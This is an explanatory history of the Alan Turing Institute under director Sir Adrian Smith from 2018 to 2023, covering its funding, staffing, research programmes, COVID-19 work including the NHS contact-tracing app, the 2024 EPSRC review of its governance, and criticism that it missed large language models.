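# Sir Adrian Smith at the Alan Turing Institute, 2018–2023

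## The institute's own account of its growth and strategy under Smith

The Alan Turing Institute is the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). It is based in the British Library in London and is named after Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime code-breaker. Sir Adrian Smith, a statistician, directed it from September 2018 until 2023. During that time, the British government published its first national AI strategy and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

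In 2013 the Council for Science and Technology, a group of experts who advise the prime minister, recommended a national centre for data science (the use of statistics and computing to draw conclusions from large amounts of data). The government agreed in 2014. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public body that funds much of Britain's university research in those fields, then held a competition for partners and chose Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick. In March 2015 EPSRC and the five universities set up the institute as a charity, under a joint venture agreement that gave the founders' appointees a permanent majority on the board.

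The institute added AI to its remit after it was founded. *Turing 2.0*, the strategy it published in March 2023, traces this change to a 2017 review of the British AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti. When Smith took over, the institute was three years old and had officially worked on AI for about a year. Its main funder was still EPSRC, which has been part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, since 2018. EPSRC provides the core funding, a grant that covers the running of the institute and some of its research.

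### Smith's appointment and other posts

Smith became known for his work in Bayesian statistics, in which the statistician starts with a probability for a hypothesis and revises it as data come in. He spent much of his later career in administration. According to a government biography, *Sir Adrian Smith*, he was principal of Queen Mary University of London for ten years, then director general for knowledge and innovation in the government's business department. He became vice-chancellor of the University of London in 2012. He had also been president of the Royal Statistical Society, and in 2017 he reviewed mathematics teaching after age 16 for the Treasury and the Department for Education.

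Smith was a natural choice for an institute that relied on public money and needed universities to cooperate. Howard Covington, then chair of the board, gave more or less that reason in the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Adrian Smith appointed to lead UK's Alan Turing Institute*, where he praised Smith's academic record and his experience of "working with and within government". The Royal Statistical Society's *Former RSS president appointed director of Alan Turing Institute* recorded Smith's own aim of ensuring that the UK "fully exploits the potential of advances in data science and ...". He wanted those advances to transform business and social systems, a broader aim than running a good research laboratory.

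Smith took on other public work while he was director. In 2019 he joined the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the government on AI. The same year he and Graeme Reid, a science policy professor, advised ministers on how to fund international research collaboration as Britain left the European Union. In November 2020 he became president of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. He held both posts until he left the institute.

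### Staff, money and universities

The simplest measure of growth is the number of employees. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021) and *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) together cover the four financial years from 2019–20, Smith's first full year, to 2022–23.

| Year to 31 March | Average staff | Staff costs | Grants awarded to universities and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 182 | £10.7m | £17.3m |
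| 2021 | 238 | £13.3m | £12.7m |
| 2022 | 283 | £17.3m | £15.8m |
| 2023 | 352 | £22.6m | £11.2m |

Staff numbers nearly doubled, and the institute seems to have shifted from mostly passing money to universities towards employing researchers and engineers itself. In 2019–20 it awarded far more in research grants than it spent on its own staff. Three years later it spent twice as much on staff as it awarded in grants. Some of the final year's drop in grants occurred because the institute had approved a batch of one-off awards the year before, but the overall direction is clear enough.

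Income also rose, though less smoothly. The Charity Commission's *Financial history THE ALAN TURING INSTITUTE* gives £37.3 million for 2020–21, £51.1 million for 2021–22 and £52.5 million for 2022–23. Much of the increase in 2021–22 came from a single £10 million EPSRC grant to prepare the new strategy. Government grants account for about £13 million of the £15 million rise over the period. In 2022–23 the research councils supplied £30.8 million, including £10 million in core funding from EPSRC, and research partners in business, government and charities supplied £10.6 million.

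The institute under Smith grew mainly on public money, while the universities contributed less. In October 2020, the first autumn of the pandemic, the institute agreed to cut each university partner's contribution from £1 million to £300,000, and it had to use reserves to cover the shortfall in its university research fund. Covington described the year as a testing one for higher education.

The number of universities linked to the institute rose from five to thirteen and then to 38, but only the second increase came under Smith. The eight universities that made it thirteen (Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary and Southampton) signed five-year partnerships on 1 April 2018, five months before he started. The other 25 won Turing Network Development Awards, grants that the institute introduced to build links with universities outside the partnership. In the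 Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2021–22* (2022), Smith welcomed the first winners, from all four nations of the UK. The awards gave universities a much looser connection to the institute than the thirteen partners had.

By 2023 the institute also listed eight strategic partners, organisations that sign up for several years and several projects. They were:

- the Lloyd's Register Foundation, an engineering safety charity
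- the consultancy Accenture
- the drug company Roche
- the British defence and security agencies, counted as one
- the Office for National Statistics
- NATS, which runs air traffic control
- the Gates Foundation
- DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research organisation

Accenture, Roche, the statistics office and DSO all signed strategic partnerships under Smith. Accenture had already worked with the institute since 2017.

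Most of the academics the institute called its own did not work for it full time. Turing Fellows kept their university jobs. *The Alan Turing Institute Turing Fellow's experience* (2021), by a fellow at the University of Cambridge, describes the arrangement as part-time secondment or visiting. When the University of Bristol announced thirty new fellows in November 2018, in fields ranging from veterinary science to the arts, it put the wider community at 400 researchers across the thirteen universities. By 2023 the institute's figure was well over 500, each linked to a university. This was a cheap way to gather a lot of talent, but it makes the institute's achievements hard to isolate, because a discovery by a Turing Fellow is normally also a discovery by a professor at a university such as Cambridge or Bristol.

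### What the institute says it did

That problem runs through everything the institute wrote about its research. An annual report is good evidence that a project took place, who paid for it and what its leaders hoped for, but poor evidence of whether the work would have happened anyway. That question matters most for a national institute. Research funders call it additionality, meaning that the institute does things a single university could not or would not do. Nobody can settle it from a list of successes that the institute chose itself. Some entries are more persuasive than others, usually because someone outside the institute used the work.

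In 2023 the institute gave its reviewers a list of five activities it called its "Jewels in the Crown", which EPSRC (2024) printed with its review. They were data-centric engineering, guidance on AI ethics and standards, the defence partnership, the Data Study Groups, and AI UK, an annual showcase. AI UK began online in March 2021 with about 1,250 people and drew more than 1,500 two years later.

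Data-centric engineering means designing and running machines, buildings and networks with the help of the data they produce. The Lloyd's Register Foundation paid £10 million to establish the programme, and Mark Girolami, an engineering professor at Cambridge, had led it since 2016. Rolls-Royce now uses software from one of its projects in designing jet engines. Another group, under Adam Sobey, wrote a program that plans fuel-efficient routes for ships. It generates many possible routes, combines the best pairs, and repeats the process over many rounds, loosely imitating natural selection. Euronav, an oil tanker company with 75 ships, adopted it. During the roll-out, Sobey's group forecast that the program would cut fuel use by about 5% compared with other routing programs. In March 2023 the foundation agreed to a second phase worth £6.5 million over ten years, after the institute had returned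 £588,000 unspent from the first.

The ethics work reached furthest into government. In 2019 the institute published guidance for the public sector on using AI ethically and safely, and it later reported that a dozen government departments had put the guidance into practice. In May 2020 the institute and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, published advice on how to explain decisions made with the help of AI, or by AI alone, to the people affected. By March 2021 more than 85 public bodies had approached the institute's public policy programme. These figures show demand and reach, but not whether the guidance led any department to build a different system or drop a bad one.

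The institute's influence is easier to trace in legislation. Bertie Vidgen, who helped to set up its online safety team, was a specialist adviser to the parliamentary committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill. By the institute's count, the government accepted 66 of the committee's 127 recommendations, though Vidgen was one voice among many. In 2022 the institute also became a core partner in the AI Standards Hub, a national project to help British organisations take part in writing technical standards for AI.

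In Data Study Groups, teams of mostly doctoral students worked intensively on a problem and data brought by a company, charity or public agency. The events originally lasted five days, and longer once the pandemic moved them online. By 2023 the institute had run 20 of them, covering more than 80 problems with over 1,000 participants. In December 2022 one team worked with a government marine laboratory that had hundreds of hours of seabed video and wanted to count sea pens, feather-shaped colonies of tiny animals. In two weeks the team produced a prototype that the laboratory estimated could find and classify sea pens with up to 95% accuracy compared with a human viewer. A university department could organise an event like this, but running 20, with clients from so many sectors, is probably easier for an institute whose job is to bring universities, companies and government together on a problem.

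Perhaps the best evidence of additionality comes from the Research Engineering Group, the institute's own software engineers and data scientists, who turn research into tools that other people can run. Over five years the group worked with colleagues on a "data safe haven", a secure computing environment in which approved researchers can analyse sensitive records. In 2022–23 the team released the code for anyone to use, and the University of Nottingham installed it. Sam Cox, an engineer at the university, said that building one from scratch would have been a massive undertaking. The comment is a rare description of what a user would have had to do without the institute, but it comes from a single user whom the institute chose to quote.

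Defence is the area of the institute's work that outsiders can check least. The institute had worked since 2017 with the Ministry of Defence, its research laboratory Dstl, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In 2022–23 MI5, the domestic security service, took the unusual step of publicly announcing a partnership with the institute. The institute ran its defence programme through a trading subsidiary, whose income rose from £2.9 million in 2020–21 to £5.6 million in 2022–23, so customers evidently wanted more of its work. One part of the programme, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, does publish. The institute opened it in June 2022, and it writes policy research on subjects such as disinformation, open-source intelligence and the cloning of voices with AI.

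Much of this work predates Smith, including data-centric engineering, the defence work and the public policy programme. So does the impetus for AI for Science and Government, a large programme funded by a UKRI grant. Smith credited Alan Wilson, a colleague at the institute, with helping to secure that grant in 2018. By the time it ended, the programme had involved more than 400 researchers and produced over 600 papers and policy reports. Smith can reasonably claim to have sustained and expanded these programmes. The clearest additions from his own period are AI UK, the security centre, the Standards Hub, the network awards and the institute's COVID-19 work.

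### A chief scientist and a new strategy

Until 2021 the institute had no chief scientist. It had a Scientific Advisory Board of outside experts, but the trustees decided that the board need not meet in 2020–21 because the institute's funding model and the national AI strategy were so uncertain. In autumn 2021, the institute appointed Girolami to the new post of chief scientist after an open competition. The University of Cambridge's *Professor Mark Girolami selected as Chief Scientist of The Alan Turing Institute* described him as responsible for creating and delivering the institute's scientific strategy and its approach to ethics. Smith added that he expected Girolami to become "a key public face of the Institute".

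Turing 2.0, the strategy that came out at the end of Smith's term, is best read as the work of a leadership team rather than Smith's alone. He signed the first foreword and was chief executive throughout its preparation. But he wrote in 2022 that Girolami was steering it, and Doug Gurr, who replaced Covington as chair in July 2022, also contributed a foreword.

The strategy kept the institute's purpose, which was to make "great leaps" in data science and AI in order to change the world for the better. Under that sat three goals: to do world-class research and apply it to national and global problems, to train people in the skills the country would need, and to inform public debate. What changed was how the institute meant to choose its research. Previously it had organised work into programmes, some built around a subject such as finance or cities and others around methods. Now it would start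 from three Grand Challenges:

- **Health**, with early diagnosis and the prediction of risk as possible missions.
- **Environment and sustainability**, for example by measuring changes in biodiversity.
- **Defence and national security**, where one suggested mission was software that defends critical computer networks by itself.

The institute said that each field it chose had to involve a serious social or economic problem, that AI had to be capable of transforming the field, and that the UK had to be well placed to build a lasting advantage in it. Health has a good case on the third test, because Britain has large collections of patient data, strong medical research and charities willing to fund long projects. The case for defence is weaker. The institute argued that the country needs a sovereign capability, which is a reason to want an advantage but does not show that Britain has one.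 The choice of fields also left it unclear where existing programmes in areas such as finance, public policy and the humanities would fit.

Alongside the challenges, the institute introduced a new university network, open to every UK university that met the eligibility rules and with as little bureaucracy as possible. The network replaced the old University Partners Board, which the institute stood down on 31 March 2023. Opening the network this widely was a sensible answer to the complaint that a national institute should not belong to a select group of universities. It also meant that the institute would have to serve many more universities just as it was promising to concentrate on fewer problems. The institute acknowledged this tension in part, saying that it needed to deepen its activities and not expand them.

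### Smith on the risks of AI

Smith's fullest statement on AI risk as director is in his foreword to the strategy. He began with the benefits: life-saving diagnoses, predictions that help governments prevent security threats, and more efficient businesses. He then warned that none of this was guaranteed. He listed overpromising, misleading claims, bias, a lack of transparency and misuse, and said that these were "problems to be solved now, not once we have released these technologies". Taken literally, this fairly demanding position would have ruled out the way companies were already releasing large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT. Smith did not draw that conclusion or propose any binding rule.

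Every item on his list concerns AI as people were already building, selling and using it. He did not discuss the possibility that much more capable systems might escape human control, which other researchers were debating loudly by the spring of 2023. The institute's security centre did hold a workshop with the government in January 2023 on the long-term risks to national security from emerging AI. But in his introductions to the three annual reports from 2021 to 2023, Smith wrote almost entirely about benefits. The closest he came to discussing risk was when he mentioned work with regulators on misinformation and on explaining AI decisions.

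The institute's accounts show that it was slow to spend money donated for research on safe and ethical AI. In 2018–19 the AI company DeepMind and the Aphorism Foundation gave it £1 million each for this research. The institute wrote in 2021 that it expected to spend the money within four years. It was spending about £200,000 to £300,000 a year, and on 31 March 2023, in the month it published Smith's warning, it still had £1.15 million of the £2 million left. The institute also paid for ethics research from other sources, so these figures are only a partial measure of how quickly it acted on its concerns.

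## The institute's COVID-19 work

The institute's COVID-19 work is a better test of it than most of its other work, because public bodies needed answers quickly and the researchers published several of their methods in enough detail for others to check. The institute ran some of the projects itself. In others, including the best known, its staff joined government-led efforts.

### Projects the institute led

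In spring 2020 Theo Damoulas and his team at the institute were forecasting air pollution in London. They adapted their software to estimate, from traffic cameras and sensors, how many people were on a street and how far apart they were. Transport for London made more than 700 changes to streets during the first wave, such as moving bus stops and widening pavements. According to the institute, Transport for London said the tool, called Project Odysseus, had provided key data for those decisions. This is good evidence that the tool was used, though Transport for London would presumably have made some of the changes anyway.

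DECOVID was more ambitious and much slower. Early in the pandemic, Chris Holmes, the institute's health programme director, led its researchers in founding the project with four partner organisations. They funded the start with money diverted from an existing EPSRC grant. The project aimed to combine detailed hospital patient records and answer urgent clinical questions, such as when to put a critically ill patient on a ventilator. By the 2020–21 annual report, the team had merged the records of 185,000 patients from two NHS trusts, in London and Birmingham, but did not expect its first results until later in 2021.

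Mark Birkin, the institute's director of urban analytics, led part of a modelling effort that the Royal Society had launched. His group simulated the daily routines of all 800,000 people in Devon to compare measures such as closing schools or shortening pub hours. The simulation was still a demonstration in 2021. Bertie Vidgen's team tested how well 1,700 people could tell true health claims from false ones. The team found that people with better numerical, health and digital skills usually did better, while education, gender and politics made little or no difference.

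### The contact-tracing app

The NHS COVID-19 app belonged to the Department of Health and Social Care. Its lead scientist was Mark Briers, who directed the institute's defence and security programme. In May 2020, Briers, Charalambides and Holmes explained in *Risk scoring calculation for the current NHSx contact tracing app* how an early version of the app would calculate whom to alert.

Phones running the app exchanged Bluetooth signals, and the strength of a signal gave a rough idea of the distance between two phones. When a user reported symptoms, the app uploaded that person's recent contacts to a central database, which scored each contact:

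risk score = minutes of contact × distance factor × infectiousness factor

The distance factor was 1 within a metre and then fell with the square of the distance, so at two metres it was a quarter. The infectiousness factor was exp(−½((t + 0.3)/2.75)²), where t is the number of days from the start of symptoms to the contact. This bell curve peaks at about the time symptoms begin. The formula could also include factors for the setting of the contact and the characteristics of the infected person, but the example below leaves both at 1. The system added up each user's scores and sent an alert if the total reached 1.83.

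That threshold came from official guidance, which treated 15 minutes at two metres as a risky contact. For such a contact three days after symptoms began, the formula gives 15 × 0.25 × 0.487, or about 1.83. On the day symptoms began, a contact at one metre would pass the threshold in under two minutes, so the formula was much stricter about close contact than a 15-minute rule would be.

Briers and colleagues acknowledged that the score did not correspond to any particular probability of infection. They proposed fixing this by having each extra point cut a person's chance of escaping infection by a fixed proportion, which could be estimated from later data. They also wanted to measure how many false alarms the app produced.

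The app that the government launched in England and Wales on 24 September 2020 instead used a system built by Google and Apple, and it alerted contacts after a positive test, if the infected user agreed. That autumn Briers led an update to how the app estimated distance. The new algorithm used a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking something through noisy measurements by combining each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones.

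In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) estimated the app's effects up to the end of December 2020. About 16.5 million people, 28% of the population, used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million alerts. Around 6% of the people alerted later tested positive, close to the 6.9% among close contacts found by human contact tracers, so the app was identifying people at real risk. The number of infections it prevented is harder to estimate, and the researchers tried two methods.

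Their first method modelled how the app worked. They multiplied the number of alerts by the share of alerted people who were infected, the share of onward transmission that a prompt quarantine could still prevent, the extent to which people actually quarantined, and the number of later cases in each chain of infection. This gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. The weakest input was how well people quarantined, since only 11% said they had followed the rules properly in one set of surveys, while more than 80% did in others. The researchers assumed quarantine was 61% effective.

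For the second method, they compared neighbouring local authorities that had had similar case rates before the launch, without modelling the mechanism. After adjusting for poverty, local income and how rural each area was, they found that the area with more app users usually had fewer cases. Each extra percentage point of users was associated with 2.3% fewer cases, against 0.8% in the first method. They estimated that the app averted 594,000 cases in total, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000.

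The gap between the two figures has two plausible explanations. Areas where many people installed the app may also have been more careful in ways the researchers could not measure, in which case the second figure includes the effect of that caution as well as the app's. Or the app may have made its users keep their distance because they knew it was monitoring them, a real benefit that the first method leaves out. Wymant and colleagues thought the truth probably lay between the two figures. Even the lower one is substantial beside the 1.9 million cases recorded in the period. But the comparison of places is less stable than its headline figure suggests. When the team grouped authorities another way, higher app use was associated with slightly more cases during the app's first few weeks.

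The institute's share of this study was smaller than its annual report implied. The report called it an analysis "by Briers and colleagues", but Briers was twelfth of thirteen authors, and three Oxford researchers did the formal analysis. The report also quoted Dido Harding, the former head of NHS Test and Trace, who credited the institute's work with showing that the app had averted about 600,000 cases, which is only the higher estimate. The evaluators were not fully independent either, since Briers was the app's lead scientist and the department that ran it helped fund the research. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) covered the app's whole first year, and none of its authors gave the institute as an affiliation.

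### The laboratory with the Royal Statistical Society

In September 2020 the institute and the Royal Statistical Society set up a laboratory to advise the Joint Biosecurity Centre, the part of NHS Test and Trace that analysed the spread of the virus. Within months the laboratory had more than 20 people, from the institute, the society and several universities. One early problem was that test results could take up to five days to arrive, so the latest local counts were always too low. A team under Holmes built a model that estimated the final count from the incomplete one, and shared it with the centre.

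A harder problem was that people do not get tested at random. Someone with a cough is far more likely to take a test than someone who feels well, so the proportion of positive tests greatly overstates how common the virus is. Dividing positive tests by the whole population understates it, because many infected people never take a test. Random surveys avoid both errors, but even a large one reaches too few people in any one town to give a precise local figure.

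In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework* (2021), Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues combined the two kinds of data. They used REACT, a large random survey in England, to measure the bias in ordinary testing across a region, then used that measurement to correct the estimates for each local authority within it. They expressed the bias as an odds ratio, which is the odds that an infected person gets tested divided by the odds that an uninfected person does.

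Suppose, as an invented example, that a region has a million people and the random survey finds that 1% of them, or 10,000, are infected. In one week 2,000 of the infected people take an ordinary test, so the odds of an infected person being tested are 2,000 to 8,000, or 1 to 4. Of the 990,000 uninfected people, 9,900 take one, so their odds are 1 to 99. The odds ratio is 99 ÷ 4, or about 25. Two towns in the region each have 100,000 people and 400 positive tests that week.

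| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests | 400 | 400 |
| Negative tests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Odds that an uninfected person gets tested | about 1 to 99 | about 1 to 49 |
| Odds for an infected person (25 times higher) | about 1 to 4 | about 1 to 2 |
| Share of infected people tested | about 20% | about 34% |
| Estimated infections | about 2,000 (2%) | about 1,200 (1.2%) |

The virus is much less common in Town B, even though the towns are equal on the usual measure, cases per 100,000 people, because Town B tests more widely and so finds a larger share of its infections. The real model does the same thing with probability distributions instead of single numbers, and lets the bias change from week to week.

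The team checked its estimates against local REACT results that it had kept out of the calculation. Over three rounds of the survey, from November 2020 to February 2021, the average error was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The test was slightly easier because the regional figures behind the correction came from the same survey, but the estimates were almost as accurate when the team left out an entire round. The method's main limitation is that it needs a random survey, which few countries ran.

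The laboratory's other notable study had a negative result. By July 2022 researchers had published 93 papers suggesting that AI could detect COVID-19 from recordings of people coughing, breathing or speaking. If true, this could have given anyone with a phone a free, instant test. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from 67,842 people, collected with the UK Health Security Agency. Of these people, 23,514 had a positive laboratory test. The team fixed its plan of analysis in advance.

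The AI initially scored 0.846, meaning that it had an 84.6% chance of rating a randomly chosen infected person as more likely to be infected than a randomly chosen uninfected one. Guessing would score 0.5. But most volunteers from NHS Test and Trace had sought a test because they felt ill, so symptoms and infection were far more closely linked in this group than among the public. An AI could therefore score well just by detecting from sound that someone was ill. When the researchers matched infected and uninfected people by age, gender and reported symptoms, the score fell to 0.619, and they suspected that other differences between the groups explained some of the remaining advantage over guessing.

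The team also tested whether the recordings added anything to a simple questionnaire. In a sample built to resemble the general population, symptoms and basic personal details scored 0.757, the recordings 0.733 and the two together 0.787. Such a small gain would hardly justify a national screening tool. The study came too late to guide the main response, but it is strong work, and a university would have struggled to assemble a sample of that size with confirmed test results without the government's testing system.

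### The 2021 review and the 18-month complaint

In late 2020 the institute held workshops on how British data scientists had responded to the pandemic. Its 2021 report, *Data science and AI in the age of COVID-19*, summarised the views of 96 participants. They thought researchers had contributed a great deal, through new projects and collaborations. Their most consistent complaint was about data, which were often late, missing or hard to combine. They also worried that minority groups were poorly represented in the data, and that researchers had struggled to explain uncertainty to ministers and the public.

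A summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin gives more detail. Participants credited much of the success to a March 2020 order that required the NHS to share confidential patient data for work on COVID-19. The order made OpenSAFELY possible, a platform through which researchers could securely analyse more than 58 million patient records. However, some hospital data were unavailable early on, and many academics could not get figures for local areas. Nobody had systematically collected data on whether people obeyed the rules. Researchers also found it difficult to learn which studies the government had used.

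MIT Technology Review (2021) drew the harsher conclusion from the same review that AI tools had made little or no difference. The UK government's data ethics centre also found that AI had played a limited role outside vaccine research. These judgements are compatible with the participants' praise, because most of the useful work was statistics and data engineering, as were most of the institute's own contributions.

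Poor access to data is a convincing explanation for a slow response, but it is also convenient for the institute, which did not control the data. The review's four main themes did not include how quickly the institute itself delivered. In *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay on Alec Muffett's blog, a former government insider complained that a technical analysis they had requested from the institute, related to COVID-19, took 18 months when a competent team could have done it in one month. By then the pandemic was over and the work was useless. The same source said that the institute's leaders seemed more interested in what they could charge.

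The source was the client and had a technical background, so the account deserves some weight. But the essay does not identify the person, the department or the analysis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay came from the institute, from waiting for data or from a change in the request. Some pandemic work was bound to take a long time. Recruiting volunteers for the cough study, for example, took a year. The essay is also hostile to the institute throughout, while the annual report is friendly and quotes satisfied officials by name. One unnamed client's account is enough to suggest that the institute may have badly failed at least one part of government, but not that it was generally slow.

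### Smith's own part

There is little evidence of what Smith himself did. He did not co-write the papers on the app, local infection rates or recorded coughs, and the institute's annual report names Briers, Holmes, Damoulas and Birkin as the people who led the work. Smith signed the foreword to the 2021 review, in which he listed the institute's projects and endorsed the call for better access to data. He may well have encouraged the laboratory, since he was a former president of the Royal Statistical Society and the laboratory's methods were close to his own field of Bayesian statistics, but neither the annual report nor his foreword credits him with setting it up. The Royal Society's modelling effort, which Birkin joined, began several months before Smith became the society's president.

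## What reviewers and critics said about the Smith years

In May 2023, in Smith's last months as director, an outside panel began reviewing the institute for its main funder, EPSRC. The resulting *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) covers the previous five years, almost exactly Smith's term, and looks ahead to the next five. It is the most thorough outside assessment of the institute in his time, though the panel judged the institute as a whole and not Smith personally.

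### The panel and its four tests

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel. The six other outside members included the chief scientific adviser at the Department for Transport and two people from Dstl, one of the institute's defence partners. None worked for a founding university or for a company that builds AI models. Kedar Pandya of EPSRC, the institute's funder, sat with the panel as an adviser, although the review also touched on EPSRC's conduct.

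The panel interviewed about 60 people, starting with Smith. More than half had jobs or advisory roles at the institute. The rest came from partner companies, government, the research councils, and universities in Britain and abroad. Interviews are good evidence of how people experienced the institute, but they cannot settle who was right when accounts conflict. The panel often reported both sides without choosing between them. For example, some interviewees thought a single university could have done the institute's research, and others thought it could not.

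The government called the institute "national" without defining the word, so the panel drew up four tests of its own.

| A national institute should | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Bring together the best people and organisations in British AI | Companies and overseas partners liked having one point of contact. Some academics saw a rival for grants and contracts. |
| Be independent and impartial, with a board to match | The founding universities had too much say. |
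| Represent the UK abroad | Interviewees from other countries admired the institute. British ones were less confident that it could represent them. |
| Have a clearly defined role in relation to government | Some departments trusted its advice. Others found that it could not always respond fast enough. |

The complaints about speed lend some support to the unnamed official's account of waiting 18 months for a COVID-19 analysis, since other government clients were evidently dissatisfied too.

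The panel thought highly of much of the research. It picked out Project Bluebird, a collaboration with NATS on an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials, and Living with Machines, which joined technology research with the humanities. It accepted that the security centre and the COVID-19 laboratory with the Royal Statistical Society had done work that could not easily have happened elsewhere, because both brought together people from many organisations. It also praised the Research Engineering Group and a sister team that develops research tools and practices as resources "that no university and few commercial firms could match". The panel's praise is much better evidence than the institute's own list of successes, and it supports the case for the engineers in particular.

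The panel then named five areas of concern: governance, the implementation of the new strategy, relationships with the rest of British AI, financial management, and operational effectiveness. It liked the vision of Turing 2.0 but could not tell which existing programmes would stop, which new ones would start or what results to expect. The leaders explained the strategy more clearly in interviews than they had in the published document. On operations, the panel worried most that nobody had settled how much research the institute should do itself and how much it should bring others together to do. The panel expected EPSRC and the government, as well as the institute, to help settle this.

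### How the founding universities kept control

The 2015 joint venture agreement contained the fault that made the others hardest to fix. Besides guaranteeing the founders their majority, it involved the board in operational decisions as well as strategy and gave every board member a veto, so one trustee could block a change that all the others wanted. The panel found that this had sometimes made decisions slow and difficult.

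The founding universities' power came from the contract, so they kept their seats and vetoes when they stopped providing core funding. Changing the contract to reduce their control required their agreement. The panel found the arrangement hard to justify and wanted it to "change fundamentally". Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reasonably led with this criticism.

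Control of the board mattered more because the universities also received grants from the institute. Alex Chalmers, an editor at the magazine *Works in Progress*, made this point in *How not to build an AI Institute*, the essay that Muffett reposted. It first appeared in Chalmers's newsletter, Chalmermagne, in early 2025. According to Chalmers, each partner university appointed a liaison whose real job was to win it as much of the institute's money as possible. By his figures, in 2019 the five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while the newer partners paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million.

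The institute's published accounts (The Alan Turing Institute, 2021) are consistent with part of this. If five founders and eight newcomers each paid the usual £1 million, their payments would match both of Chalmers's figures, and the institute's grants in 2019–20 were more than enough to cover the nearly £14 million he counted. But the charge depends on the split between founders and newcomers, and the evidence for that split is Chalmers's essay.

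Some of the gap also has a more innocent explanation. The newer universities had joined only the year before, and by Chalmers's own account the founders had also received less than they paid in during their first couple of years. Chalmers's language also wrongly implies that a grant is a profit, when the university has to spend it on research. Even so, trustees whose universities compete for the institute's money have a conflict of interest, regardless of which universities gain most.

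Smith inherited this contract. Neither the panel nor Chalmers recorded whether he tried to renegotiate it, and he would have needed the founders' consent. EPSRC was better placed to force a change because it was a founder and the main funder. The founders accepted revised constitutional documents within months of the review, once EPSRC funding depended on it.

### The audits, the conditions and the funder's share of the blame

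Two UKRI audit teams worked alongside the panel. The team that examined governance gave the institute "moderate" assurance, the rating for an organisation that needs some improvements. It described the system as good overall, while the panel called for fundamental change. Their conclusions differed because the auditors mainly checked whether committees, reports and risk controls worked, while the panel also asked who held power and whether that suited a national institute. The auditors agreed that the founders needed to update the constitutional documents. They also questioned the institute's decision, which it reviewed every year, not to have an internal auditor.

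The team that examined funding gave only "limited" assurance, for three reasons:

- **Timesheets.** Staff did not complete them consistently. When people divided their time between projects, the institute could not show that the salary costs it charged to UKRI matched the hours they had worked.
- **Overheads.** The institute had no method for calculating the cost of buildings and administration on each project. It used a flat rate that EPSRC had accepted as a temporary solution.
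- **Accounting.** The institute recorded core spending when it paid a bill, not when it incurred the cost. EPSRC had previously advised it to do so.

EPSRC therefore shared responsibility for the overheads and the accounting, but the institute alone was to blame for the timesheet failures, which its chief executive's team should have caught. UKRI responded by checking the institute's final spending statements more closely before making the last payment on a grant. The audit found inadequate records but did not show that anyone had misspent money. The institute's accounts for 2022–23 received a clean audit opinion.

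The panel could not work out from the institute's documents how it had used its core funding, and it received no financial projections for the next five years. But the panel also criticised EPSRC for awarding core funding one year at a time for the previous couple of years, which had stopped the institute from planning ahead and made it seriously risky to start long programmes. This partly excuses Smith, since an institute that does not know next year's budget can hardly promise a firm five-year plan. However, the institute could have drawn up a plan for each likely level of funding.

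The panel recommended another five years of core funding on four conditions. The institute had to reform its governance by the end of 2024. By March 2024 it also had to explain in detail what Turing 2.0 would achieve, produce a delivery plan with milestones and measures of success, and prepare a five-year financial plan. The panel recommended that EPSRC pay at least £15 million a year, including some extra money for research programmes, which probably explains why the figure was higher than the £10 million of core funding that The Alan Turing Institute (2023) reported for 2022–23.

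The panel recommended five more years of funding, so it is unlikely to have thought the institute was failing. But three of the four conditions required plans that a well-run organisation would normally have when it launches a new strategy.

### Did the institute miss large language models?

The panel did not address the best-known criticism of the institute, that it had missed the rise of large language models. Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". In June 2023 the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague wrote that it had "demonstrably not kept the UK at the cutting edge" and that the government should wind it down, according to Times Higher Education.

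In its place they wanted a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would test advanced AI and work out how to understand and control it. A technical expert would lead it, free to recruit top talent and form partnerships with companies quickly. Blair and Hague hoped it would become the "brain" of an international AI regulator.

Their criticism had two parts, one fairer than the other. Blair and Hague noted that the AI company Google DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year. The institute's entire income in 2022–23 was about a twentieth of that, and much of it was tied to particular projects, so nobody could reasonably have expected it to build models that competed with DeepMind's.

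Warning the government was much cheaper. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the Tony Blair Institute complained in its report that the government's advisers had not picked up on language models until ChatGPT made headlines. Nor had they picked up on the transformer, the design those models depend on. The report did not single out the Turing Institute, since it made the same complaint about the AI strategies of the University of Cambridge and the government.

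Smith called the comments on the Turing "ill-informed" and said the Tony Blair Institute had not consulted widely. He pointed to the Turing's work with industry and the public sector, and argued that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI and should invest significantly in research. In another reply he listed briefings for officials, training, roundtables and media interviews on language models. These replies do not show when the Turing recognised the importance of language models or whom it told, which is the main question.

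Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who directed the institute's research on the foundations of AI, replied that "hindsight is a wonderful thing". Chalmers reports that the institute's senior researchers thought language models had surprised the whole world, but he countered that *State of AI*, a widely read annual report, had covered them in 2019, the year British newspapers reported that OpenAI was holding back its model GPT-2. The technology was public well before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT's popularity may have surprised almost everyone.

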